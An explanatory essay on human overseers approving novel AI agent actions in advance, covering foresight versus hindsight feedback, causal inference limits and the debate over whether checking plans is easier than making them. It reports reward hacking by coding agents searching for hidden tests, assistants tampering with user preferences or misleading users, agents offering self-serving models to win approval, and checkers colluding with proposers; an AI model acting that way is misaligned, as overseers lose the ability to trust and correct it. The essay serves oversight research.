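# Human overseers predicting the consequences of novel AI actions before approving them

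## Approving an action before its effects are known

Advance approval is a way of controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which a person, or a trusted system acting on their behalf, judges a proposed action before anyone has seen its effects. Regulators recommend it for the riskier actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands themselves. Some researchers also propose it as a basis for training future systems whose plans people may not be able to fully check. Both uses depend largely on how well the judge can predict an action's effects.

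Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its payment system. The company has always waited a day before retrying a declined card. The agent now proposes to send every declined charge to a second payment processor within seconds, and estimates that the company would collect more of what its customers owe. The manager who must approve or reject this knows what happens when the company retries after a day, and she remembers using the second processor during an outage, but she has never seen anyone reroute charges instantly. Revenue might rise, but some customers might pay twice, or banks might mistake the burst of repeat charges for fraud and start blocking legitimate ones.

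The manager is the *overseer*, meaning the person, team or trusted system that rates or permits an AI system's actions. If she said yes, that would be an *approval*, a rating or permission based on how good the action looks in advance and not on what it later causes. A *step* is the unit of behaviour that she rates at one time. Here it is the whole change, though the company could instead have her rule on each command. The proposal is a *novel action* because it is unlike the actions whose effects she has observed or studied. Novelty is relative to the overseer, so the same proposal would not be novel to an engineer who had watched a hundred companies reroute their charges.

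### A gate or a training signal

The agent waits, and the change goes ahead only if the manager approves it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends this kind of control in its framework for AI agents, which says organisations should define checkpoints that require human approval, for instance before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Fintech News Singapore, reporting on the framework, gives making payments as an example.

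*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, it becomes impossible for humans to approve each one. It recommends that developers match the checks to an action's risk and reversibility, and relax them for agents that have proved reliable. That is sensible for routine work, but an agent's record of reliability is the weakest evidence about actions unlike those it has already taken.

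Approval can also be a training signal. The overseer rates many actions, and training adjusts the system to produce more actions like those that got high ratings. The rating doesn't have to block or allow any action.

Mistakes have different effects in the two uses. If the manager at the gate wrongly approves an action, customers pay twice that afternoon, but the agent itself does not change. If an overseer in training overrates a whole class of actions, customers may not be harmed at the time, but the system learns to produce that class and keeps producing it where the overseer is not looking. An overseer in training can, however, take longer to judge an action than a manager with a queue of requests, who has minutes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a proposal for training AI systems on far-sighted ratings without rewarding them for later results, point out that such ratings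 could come from prediction markets or entire research projects, since training can happen offline.

### Rewards and how systems exploit them

Ratings usually shape a system through reinforcement learning (RL). The system tries actions, and the training procedure scores its behaviour with a number, the *reward*, then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action. In ordinary RL, each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it until the task ends. An early action that gets no immediate reward can therefore become more frequent if it makes a large reward possible later. This is how RL produces long-range plans, including ones no human thought of.

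The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the designers want. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly but that the designers would reject if they understood it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes some early cases. A simulated boat circled to collect power-ups and never finished its race. A simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball hovered in front of it instead, and the person scoring it mistakenly thought it had succeeded.

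Current systems exploit their rewards in more elaborate ways. Developers often train coding agents on real software problems and reward them when their code passes a set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested frontier models on unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Models looked through the project's history for the official fix, and some then searched the file system for hidden tests. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers leaked more easily.

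How often models reward hack depends heavily on the task, so a clean record on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured exploit rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But Rogero also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another set of tasks.

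### Foresight and hindsight

Developers who distrust rewards for results can instead train an AI on human judgments of decisions made before the results are known. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, compares the two approaches using an AI adviser that helps a business decide on trades, product launches and hires. If developers train the adviser on business returns, it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Alternatively, it can learn to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. Developers can also combine the approaches by using the supervisor's judgment to narrow the options and predicted long-term results to choose among those that look about equally good.

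*Foresight feedback* is the judgment an overseer gives before seeing an action's consequences, and *hindsight feedback* is the judgment they give after seeing real or simulated consequences. Ratings between these extremes vary in *outcome dependence*, the degree to which they draw on what the action actually led to.

If an adviser recommends a reckless product launch and the main rival goes bankrupt the same week, hindsight feedback rewards the recommendation, though a careful supervisor would have marked it down. Results are still informative for anyone who decides often, because luck tends to even out, so an article from London Business School goes too far when it concludes from such cases that results are irrelevant as a measure of a decision's quality. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand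 forecasters to different kinds of accountability over a ten-month tournament. Earlier research had warned that holding people responsible for outcomes worsens their judgment, but this experiment found that it had long-term benefits in a changing environment. An overseer who never learns how things turned out misses those benefits.

Researchers who train language models make a related distinction between *outcome-based supervision*, which scores the final result of a task, and *process-based supervision*, which scores each step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that most RL for reasoning tasks uses only final results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, about the same as the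 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. But among problems with correct final answers, the first model had made at least one reasoning error in 19.8% of cases and the second in 11.4%. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks for two days using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) later found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision on mathematics problems, with every amount of data they tried. But mathematics makes step-by-step judgment easy. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a reference solution next to the model's attempt, and no overseer of a novel action has one. In mathematics, a wrong step also rarely leads to a right answer, and they expect good process and good results to diverge more often in other domains. For example,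 manipulating a user may well raise the satisfaction the user reports.

Process-based supervision doesn't always require foresight, because a person can score each step separately but base the scores on how the whole task turned out. Uesato and colleagues trained one of their scoring models this way, labelling each step by whether the final answer was correct. For an overseer facing an unfamiliar proposal, whether the feedback depends on outcomes matters more than the number of steps, because it determines how much the overseer must forecast.

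### Why anyone would judge in advance

Waiting for results is usually a better way to find out what an action does than trying to predict it, but some effects cannot be undone. If a manager lets an AI agent reroute a company's charges to see whether the banks will cut the company off, they may do so permanently.

Other effects appear too late to train on. Ought's examples include the long-term consequences of vaccines and policy decisions, where gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". People can still act well in some of these cases. Engineers had never watched a similar telescope unfold, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Ought hopes to extend this kind of confidence to AI by breaking long tasks into short ones that a person can judge. Whether that works for a novel action depends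 on how much of the action consists of familiar parts.

Safety researchers give the most weight to the argument about tampering, in which a system corrupts the measurement of its own success. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that developers train to maximise a user's total satisfaction over many conversations. The assistant could raise its score by gradually shifting the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rated each action by itself, the assistant might still happen to change the user's preferences, but the higher ratings that followed would add nothing to the score of the action that caused the change, so training would not favour that action. Uesato and colleagues argue that watching for tampering and penalising it would cover only the tampering that people can detect, and a slow drift in someone's preferences is hard to measure.

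Under foresight feedback, a system can earn a good rating by making its proposal sound better than it is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the example of a shopping assistant that tells a customer that a television has the 8K resolution he asked for. He rates the advice highly, then finds out that the television doesn't have it. They propose hindsight feedback, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Farquhar and colleagues object that ratings based on consequences bring back the incentive for multi-step schemes. They would keep foresight feedback and deal with flattering or misleading replies by other means. The choice depends partly on which failure one fears more, and may be different for a shopping assistant than for a system that can outplan its overseers.

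### The price of judging in advance

An overseer who approves an action before its effects are known has to predict them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a developer can reward a system for low power consumption and small area without knowing how to lay out a chip. But the developer would need an expert's knowledge of layout to rate each placement of a component as the system makes it. Paul Christiano's early proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose the actions their overseer would rate most highly, also depends on what the overseer can predict.

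An overseer can err by approving a harmful action or by rejecting a good one. Farquhar and colleagues accept many errors of the second kind. They expect a system under their method to miss some excellent strategies because no human would have understood them, and since present systems pose limited risks, they do not recommend the method for those systems. They write that a strategy nobody understands may be a good one that humans never discovered, or a bad one that the reward scores too highly because it falls outside familiar cases, and they do not assume that an overseer can tell which.

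### Three ways for an action to be novel

Instant rerouting is a new action, so the company has no record of its effects, and the manager must reason from what she knows about processors and banks. She can at least see that the action is unfamiliar, and can ask for help or a smaller trial.

A new situation is easier to miss. Suppose the agent asks to run the usual next-day retry, which the manager has approved many times, on a morning when a large bank has just replaced its software. The request looks normal, but the manager's experience comes from conditions that no longer hold. Longer tasks make this more likely, as Farquhar and colleagues observe, because they let agents reach states less familiar to humans. Rogero describes a close parallel in machine learning, in which models that doctors might have used to spot pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with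 more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. An overseer's intuition may unknowingly rely on a similar shortcut.

A routine action can also have new consequences when it is done at a much larger scale. Suppose staff refund a few duplicate charges every day without trouble, and the agent proposes to refund two hundred thousand overnight. Every refund is correct, but together they would empty the account from which the company pays its suppliers. Uesato and colleagues warn that innocuous-looking decisions can have large effects, "particularly in aggregate". If the manager were shown one refund at a time, she would not see the problem, so her ability to notice what is new depends partly on how much of the action she is asked to approve at once.

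Testing an overseer's foresight requires recording their predictions before the effects appear and comparing them with what happens, for both familiar and novel actions. The test must also separate bad forecasts from other failures. IMDA warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system too readily, and a manager who approves an action without reading the request has made no forecast. When overseers do review a novel action carefully, how much worse do they predict its effects than those of a familiar one, and is the gap large enough to make their judgment the weakest part of the approval process?

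## Why past observations do not settle what a new action will do

An overseer who has to predict the effects of an unfamiliar action will usually look at the records first. The manager in the payments example has years of logs showing which charges went through, when, and with which processor. As long as the company keeps operating the same way, the manager can use those logs to predict next month's collections well. But even complete and accurate logs are a much weaker guide to what will happen if the company does something different.

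### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. At the lowest level, *seeing*, someone asks what one observation suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. At the next level, *doing*, they ask what will happen after an *intervention*, which means acting on something to set its value. At the top level, *imagining*, they ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y when someone observes x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone makes x happen. An overseer deciding whether to approve an action needs P(y | do(x)), but a log of past events supplies P(y | x).

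The outcome of a new action can differ greatly from what past observations suggest. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who rolls two dice out of sight and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero. But if the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is zero only one time in six.

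Their invented medical example is closer to an overseer's problem. Patients who took a certain drug survived 74% of the time, and patients who did not take it survived 32% of the time. But if a health official gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug helps patients who are naturally resistant to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have. The drug's record looks good because the doctors chose well whom to treat, and an official who took that record as a reason to treat everyone would cause deaths.

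### Restarting the servers

The same thing can happen with an AI agent that maintains a company's servers. Suppose engineers have logged 200 outages and restarted the affected server in half of them. The agent now proposes to restart the affected server in every outage.

| Fault | Outages with a restart | Recovered | Outages without a restart | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90 | 95% | 10 | 90% |
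| Major | 10 | 30% | 90 | 35% |
| All | 100 | 88.5% | 100 | 40.5% |

A manager who sees only the bottom row will conclude that restarting more than doubles the chance of recovery. But the engineers mostly restarted servers that had minor faults, and those tend to recover anyway. A restart adds five percentage points for a minor fault and takes away five for a major one. The log contains 100 faults of each kind, so the effect of restarting every time is

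P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%.

Never restarting also gives 62.5% (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 35%). The engineers already do slightly better than either policy, at 64.5%, because they usually restart when it helps. If the manager approved the proposal, recoveries would fall.

The corrected figure weights the recovery rate for each kind of fault by how common that fault is among all outages. The misleading 88.5% weights the same rates by how common each fault was among the outages where engineers chose to restart. The corrected figure is right only if nothing but severity affects both the engineers' choice and the recovery. If engineers also preferred to restart when traffic was light, and nobody logged the traffic, the corrected figure could be wrong too, and no one could tell from the log.

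### What more data cannot do

A longer log of the same kind would not solve the problem, as Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem. They describe a system with a *structural causal model*, which has a rule for setting each variable's value from other variables and unobserved background factors, and gives the probabilities of those factors. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Anyone with the complete model could answer questions at all three levels, but people usually have only some of the data the system produces.

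According to the theorem, data from one level almost never settle every question at the level above. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions when the data are observations and the questions are about interventions. Whatever the true model is, another model would produce exactly the same records but respond differently to some intervention.

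Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the same records are consistent with two different results of a new action. Half the patients in a population get a treatment, half recover, and the records show no correlation between the two. If the treatment does nothing, giving it to everyone would leave recovery at 50%. But the records would look the same, however many patients they covered, if a quarter of all patients needed the treatment to recover and never got it. Giving it to everyone would then raise recovery to 75%.

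The theorem rules out drawing causal conclusions from records alone, but much of the field consists of finding modest assumptions that are enough when combined with records. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the study of interventions as needing assumptions beyond those for studying associations. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure that takes a causal question, some data and a model of the analyst's assumptions, and determines whether the data and assumptions are enough to answer the question. An overseer could use a negative result, because she would then know that her prediction was a guess.

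An overseer who gives feedback in hindsight doesn't have to predict an action's consequences, but she still has to work out which outcomes the action caused. That requires imagining what would have happened without it. If the manager approves instant rerouting and collections rise, she has to judge whether they would have risen anyway. In the medical example, no experiment can show whether a particular patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug, because nobody can go back and treat that patient.

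### When the log has no entry

Correcting for severity worked because the log contained outages with and without a restart. Now suppose the agent proposes to wipe a failed server and rebuild it from last night's backup, which nobody at the company has ever done. The same formula requires the recovery rates of rebuilt servers with minor faults and with major faults. Both are averages over zero cases. The company could log another thousand outages, or record fifty more details about each, and still be unable to calculate either rate.

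*3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's hierarchy, lists two ways to estimate the effect of an intervention: running a randomised trial or calculating the effect from a causal model. An overseer who must judge an action before anyone tries it can use only the causal model.

In this case the model might be an account of why servers fail. Perhaps minor faults come from programs using up the memory, which a restart clears, while major faults come from corrupted data, which a restart does not fix. If so, a rebuild should cure major faults, but the company would lose every transaction since the backup. The manager cannot check the whole forecast against the log, but she can check parts of it, such as whether the backups open, how long one takes to copy, and whether the data on previously failed servers were corrupt. She will learn less about how these parts interact, for instance if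 fifty servers try to copy their backups at once.

Past actions also offer a rough starting point. If most of the team's earlier fixes changed the recovery rate by a few points, the manager should be suspicious of a claim that the rebuild will add forty. But this comparison assumes the rebuild is similar to those fixes, and she has less reason to assume that the more novel it is.

How good a model people can build depends on the subject. Bareinboim and colleagues note that physicists and chemists often claim to have quite precise knowledge of the mechanisms they study, and someone with that knowledge can simulate an untried intervention. They also think it may be impossible to determine the mechanisms precisely in many practical settings, especially in complex systems that include people.

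### When people change their behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued against predicting the effects of a new policy with equations fitted to data from earlier policies, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Such equations summarise how households and firms behaved, which depended partly on the policies they expected. When the policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and the old equations no longer predict it accurately.

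The usual example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might hope to create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But this policy leads workers and firms to expect higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, so the past relationship breaks down and the gain in jobs fades.

In a structural causal model, an intervention changes one rule and leaves the others the same. Lucas pointed out that rules describing people's decisions may change too. Banks set their fraud filters when merchants waited a day between retries. If the manager assumes that banks will keep approving the same share of charges when retries arrive within seconds, she makes the mistake Lucas described. She would do better to model the banks' aim of stopping fraud and ask how a burst of instant retries would look to them. This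 is harder, because she has to be right about the banks' aims and about what they can see.

### Carrying knowledge to a new setting

An action that is new in one setting has often been tried in another. Pearl and Bareinboim studied *transportability*, which is when knowledge of an effect carries over from one setting to another. The analyst draws a diagram of the causal mechanisms and marks those that may differ between the settings. In some cases, a formula can then derive the effect in the new setting from experiments in the old setting and observations in the new one. In other cases, the theory shows that no such formula exists, so the analyst must either experiment in the new setting or make further assumptions.

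Suppose the company in the restart example opens a second data centre where only 20% of faults are major. If restarts work the same way there, the manager can reuse the recovery rates for each type of fault and change only the weights, which requires a count of major and minor faults but no new experiment. Restarting every time gives an overall recovery rate of 82%, compared with 79% for never restarting, so a policy that made no difference at the old site helps at the new one. At a site where 80% of faults are major, the same calculation gives 43% with restarts and 46% without, so the policy does harm.

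But suppose the new servers take an hour to reload their data after a restart, while the old ones took a minute. The mechanism is now different, so reweighting the old recovery rates won't correct them. The overseer can use the mathematics to work out what follows from a diagram that marks this difference, but she can only mark it if she knows about the reload time.

In *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), the statistician Andrew Gelman prefers multilevel models for this kind of problem. These estimate an effect separately for each setting, as well as how much it varies between settings. If the company had tried restarts at thirty sites, a multilevel model could give a plausible range for the thirty-first without anyone listing every difference between the sites. That is probably more practical for a busy overseer than drawing diagrams. But the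 model needs results from earlier sites, which do not exist for an action nobody has tried.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

All of this would be true even if the agent knew no more than its overseer. A more capable agent may have a better model of the servers than she does, and may propose actions whose effects it can predict but she cannot. Many plans for overseeing such systems depend on the hope that overseers can judge proposals they could not have come up with.

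An overseer has a limited ability to predict which actions an AI will propose. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, holds that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent one's exact moves. If you could always predict where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move next, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself.

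People can still predict some things about a system whose actions they cannot foresee. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they expected it to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after this state, in which someone is unsure what a system will do but fairly sure how things will end. The entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's options. You would therefore make the same prediction about both programs on each turn. But if RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, and you expect to beat it sooner. The same move from Deep Blue probably has an advantage that you missed, so you expect to do worse.

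This gives an overseer a reason to approve a strange action, as a Go player might have trusted AlphaGo's Move 37 without understanding it. But that reason comes almost entirely from her beliefs about the agent. Everyone knew that Deep Blue was trying to win at chess, whereas an overseer may be unsure what her agent is aiming for. If so, a surprisingly effective action may bring about something she doesn't want, as Deep Blue's moves did for its opponent. Approving each action in advance was attractive partly because it might keep a system safe even if its aims were wrong. An overseer loses that protection if she approves actions because she trusts the agent's aims.

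### Is judging an action easier than finding it?

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of that list. He argues that people cannot inspect an AGI's output and tell whether its consequences will be good, because the output passes through a vast world that people only partly understand before it has its real effects. He adds that the AGI searches options people would not think of, and that if it can do something important that nobody can do now, it must be using facts people lack, so they cannot work out the results from what they know. He concludes that an AI whose plans a person could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than humans in the domain those plans cover.

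Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They might follow every part of the drawing and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on laws of physics they have never heard of. The example illustrates how foresight can fail, but it does not show that people cannot judge what they do not understand, since the same person could build the machine and feel the cold air. Yudkowsky answers that the first serious mistake with a dangerous system would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the result. His argument therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the limits of human understanding.

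Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI systems could plausibly exist soon and have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he considers Yudkowsky's claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks it conflicts with experience in research and development, where verifying work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. A mediocre scientist can recognise an important idea she would never have had, and a customer can tell that a chip is fast without knowing how to design one.

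Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, relies on the same principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a program, but if a language model points to a line and names an input that makes it fail, a person can check that claim fairly easily. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives a precise formal version of the popular belief that discovering true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone has supplied.

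These examples are of limited help to someone approving a novel action. The customer learns that the chip is fast by running programs on it, so the feedback comes after a safe trial. An overseer who must decide before anything runs has only the blueprints, and experience with finished chips is weak evidence that she will judge blueprints correctly. Cousot and colleagues' checker also starts from an exact statement about the program, and "the consequences will be good" is far less exact.

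### Wentworth's objection

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives his best guess that he and Christiano differ over whether checking a solution is easier than finding one. He thinks people believe checking is easy because they are thinking of problems like passwords and equations. Computer scientists put these in a class called NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking probably is easier than solving within that class, but that doesn't show that the same is true outside it.

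Checking a program can be harder than writing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Checking is harder because the checker must handle any program, including one that somebody designed to mislead, while the writer needs only one that works.

A checker who cannot tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for one where the answer is obvious. An overseer can likewise reject actions whose consequences she cannot predict, though she will lose some good ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in their training method. But an action can also look obviously fine and not be. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found an honest mistake in it.

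Wentworth's objection applies even when the calculation is easy and the agent is honest. In many fields, most of the expertise lies in knowing which questions to ask, and someone who lacks it will not notice what she has failed to check. With the restart log, a manager can correct the figures in a minute if she thinks to ask how severe the faults were. Otherwise, she will find 88.5% against 40.5% convincing, however carefully she checks the arithmetic.

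### What each side has to assume

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the actions worth having from an advanced system depend on facts its overseers don't know, that they can neither learn those facts in time nor try the action on a small scale, and that a single bad approval would be catastrophic. These assumptions mostly fail for the company's payments, because the manager could let the agent reroute one charge in a hundred and wait a month to see the results. They are much more plausible for the kind of action he has in mind, one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Even there, he writes that he would accept a plan with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, so he is not demanding certainty.

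Christiano's position works only if overseers can refuse the actions they don't understand and still get enough use from the rest, and if people can recognise a flaw once someone shows it to them. An overseer could then have other AI systems search a plan for flaws and judge the ones they report, instead of searching the whole plan herself. Yudkowsky objects that a sufficiently advanced checker might make a deal with the system it is checking and let the plan through. Christiano's position therefore also depends on checkers that are about as capable as the proposer and do not collude with it. That seems a reasonable assumption below some level of capability, and the two men disagree partly about how much useful work AI systems can do before they pass that level.

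Wentworth's argument requires that some of the properties that matter are not easy to check. This is the least demanding of the three positions, and probably the hardest to deny. Oversight could still often succeed if it is true, since an overseer who misses some problems may catch enough of the others to be worth having. Researchers have measured how often people correctly foresee the effects of untried interventions.

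The causal hierarchy theorem poses a problem when the agent proposing a novel action also supplies a model of how the action would work. Checking that model is easier for the overseer than inventing one, and the natural way to check it is against past records. But for any set of records, there are models that fit equally well and disagree about the effect of some intervention. An agent seeking approval could choose the model that favours its proposal, and the overseer would find no conflict with the records. To tell the models apart, she would have to find another prediction on which they differ and test it with an action small enough to undo.

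## Approval-directed agents and how to rate uncertain actions

In a December 2014 essay, which Arbital hosts as *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano proposed an AI agent called Arthur with an overseer called Hugh. For every choice, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Most people who worried about advanced AI at the time imagined systems that pursue goals, and asked how to choose goals that humans could live with. Arthur has no goal of that kind. Hugh would not want Arthur to lie to him, so Arthur does not lie, even if a lie would lead to a result Hugh likes. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes the hope for such agents in much the same way, and adds that it "sounds much simpler than it is".

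Hugh rarely rates an action himself. In the simplest version, Arthur predicts how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. A comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to illustrate why the thinking time matters. AlphaZero's neural network produces a move at once, but the program may choose a different one after a long search through possible continuations. Arthur is likewise supposed to predict the rating Hugh would give after thinking.

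In another version, which is closer to how developers train AI now, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh has entered. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it when the stakes were high.

### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano writes that the quality of the decisions made by Arthur, the agent, is limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because Arthur does something only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, his overseer. He illustrates the loss with chess, where Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that are actually good. If Arthur sees a queen sacrifice that wins in twenty moves, but Hugh would still call it a blunder after hours of study, Arthur does not play it.

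Hugh could still gain a lot from such an agent. Since Arthur only predicts his ratings, one Hugh can oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, with assistants and powerful computers to help. Hugh can rate smaller decisions too. If he rates Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine instead of the final move, the resulting player could be much stronger than he is. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer of Arthur's successor.

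More time and more assistants help Hugh reason from what he knows, but they do not give him observations that nobody has made. Christiano also gives the imagined Hugh the benefit of hindsight. Hindsight would help him rate a novel action, but the rating would then depend on Arthur's forecast of the outcome, so Arthur would again be choosing actions for their predicted results.

In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano calls it a fundamental drawback that approval-directed agents "only have as much foresight as the user". Their users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though he thinks it is fine if a person needs days to evaluate a decision the AI makes in seconds. The same limit applies to Farquhar and colleagues' MONA, a later formal version of the idea.

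### Failing gracefully

Christiano's main argument for accepting this limit is that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and looks at proposals only superficially, Christiano expects Arthur to behave lackadaisically and Hugh to notice soon. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal would work hard at the wrong thing and have a reason to hide the problem. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, Hugh merely gets less out of Arthur than he could have.

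The later essay adds that Arthur needs only a very vague understanding of people to predict that Hugh would not approve of Arthur killing him. Arthur could be slightly wrong about what Hugh wants in many ways and still ask him what to do and avoid manipulating him, and Christiano expects that to correct the remaining errors in time. By Christiano's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system might learn that humans approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and kill its users because the rule implies it should. Christiano replied that any human would find this a comically bad prediction of what Hugh would approve of, so the question is how hard it is for a machine to recognise that the prediction is bad.

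The argument for graceful failure concerns harms that are obvious from the description of the action. Nobody needs a forecast to know that Hugh would reject "kill Hugh". The harm is not obvious in a proposal to retry declined cards within seconds, and an apathetic Hugh might rate it very highly. Graceful failure is therefore less reassuring for novel actions whose harmful consequences take work to predict.

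### A bridge that may collapse

Even an overseer who knows exactly what will happen can mislead Arthur by using a bad rating method. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for sure whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a detour, and Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

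Hugh will give crossing a 1 if the bridge is sound, and will give the detour a 1 if the bridge is about to fall. Arthur therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, and drives onto the bridge. He takes a 1% chance of death to save a few minutes, which most people would not accept, because Hugh's ratings show only which action is best, not how much worse the other one is.

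Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate the action by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are. For example, a detour might always get a rating of 0.995, while crossing gets 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it falls.

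| Hugh's ratings | Crossing, if the bridge holds | Crossing, if it falls | Detour, if the bridge holds | Detour, if it falls | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, others 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Ratings that reflect stakes | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Arthur now takes the detour. If the chance of collapse is p, crossing has an expected rating of 1 − p, so Arthur crosses only when p is below 0.5%. In effect, Hugh's ratings make a collapse 200 times as bad as a detour. If he thinks a collapse is a million times as bad, he should rate the detour 0.999999, and few people can rate that finely. Christiano has since suggested asking overseers how much better one action is than another, because errors in two separate scores can easily be larger than the difference between them.

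### When Hugh does not know either

Unlike Hugh, overseers of novel actions seldom know what will happen. Suppose Hugh, like Arthur, has to estimate the risk. If he also arrives at 1%, he rates crossing 0.99 and the detour 0.995, and Arthur takes the detour. Even the crude rule works now, because the detour is the best action given what Hugh knows and so gets the rating of 1.

But suppose the bridge is a new design, and Hugh, thinking of older bridges, estimates the risk at 0.1%. He would rate crossing at 0.999. Arthur still estimates the risk at 1%, but it chooses by Hugh's rating, which it predicts correctly, so it drives across. Arthur's better forecast makes no difference unless Hugh hears about it and believes it. Overestimating the risk does less harm. If the true risk is 0.1% and Hugh thinks it is 2%, Arthur takes an unnecessary detour.

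Hugh's ratings therefore have to get both the stakes and the probabilities right. Christiano notes that rating is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. He also recommends that in high-stakes settings Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur also asks when it wrongly believes it knows. This would catch Arthur's mistakes about Hugh but not Hugh's own mistake about the bridge, because the real Hugh would also rate crossing it 0.999.

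### Searching for Hugh's mistakes

Hugh can do a lot of harm even if he is almost never wrong. Suppose one possible action in 10,000 is a trap, meaning that it is harmful but Hugh would rate it above every good action. If Arthur considers ten actions at random, the chance that they include a trap is about 0.1%. If it considers 100,000, Hugh's judgment is just as good, but the chance is above 99.99%, and Arthur will take the trap because it has the highest rating.

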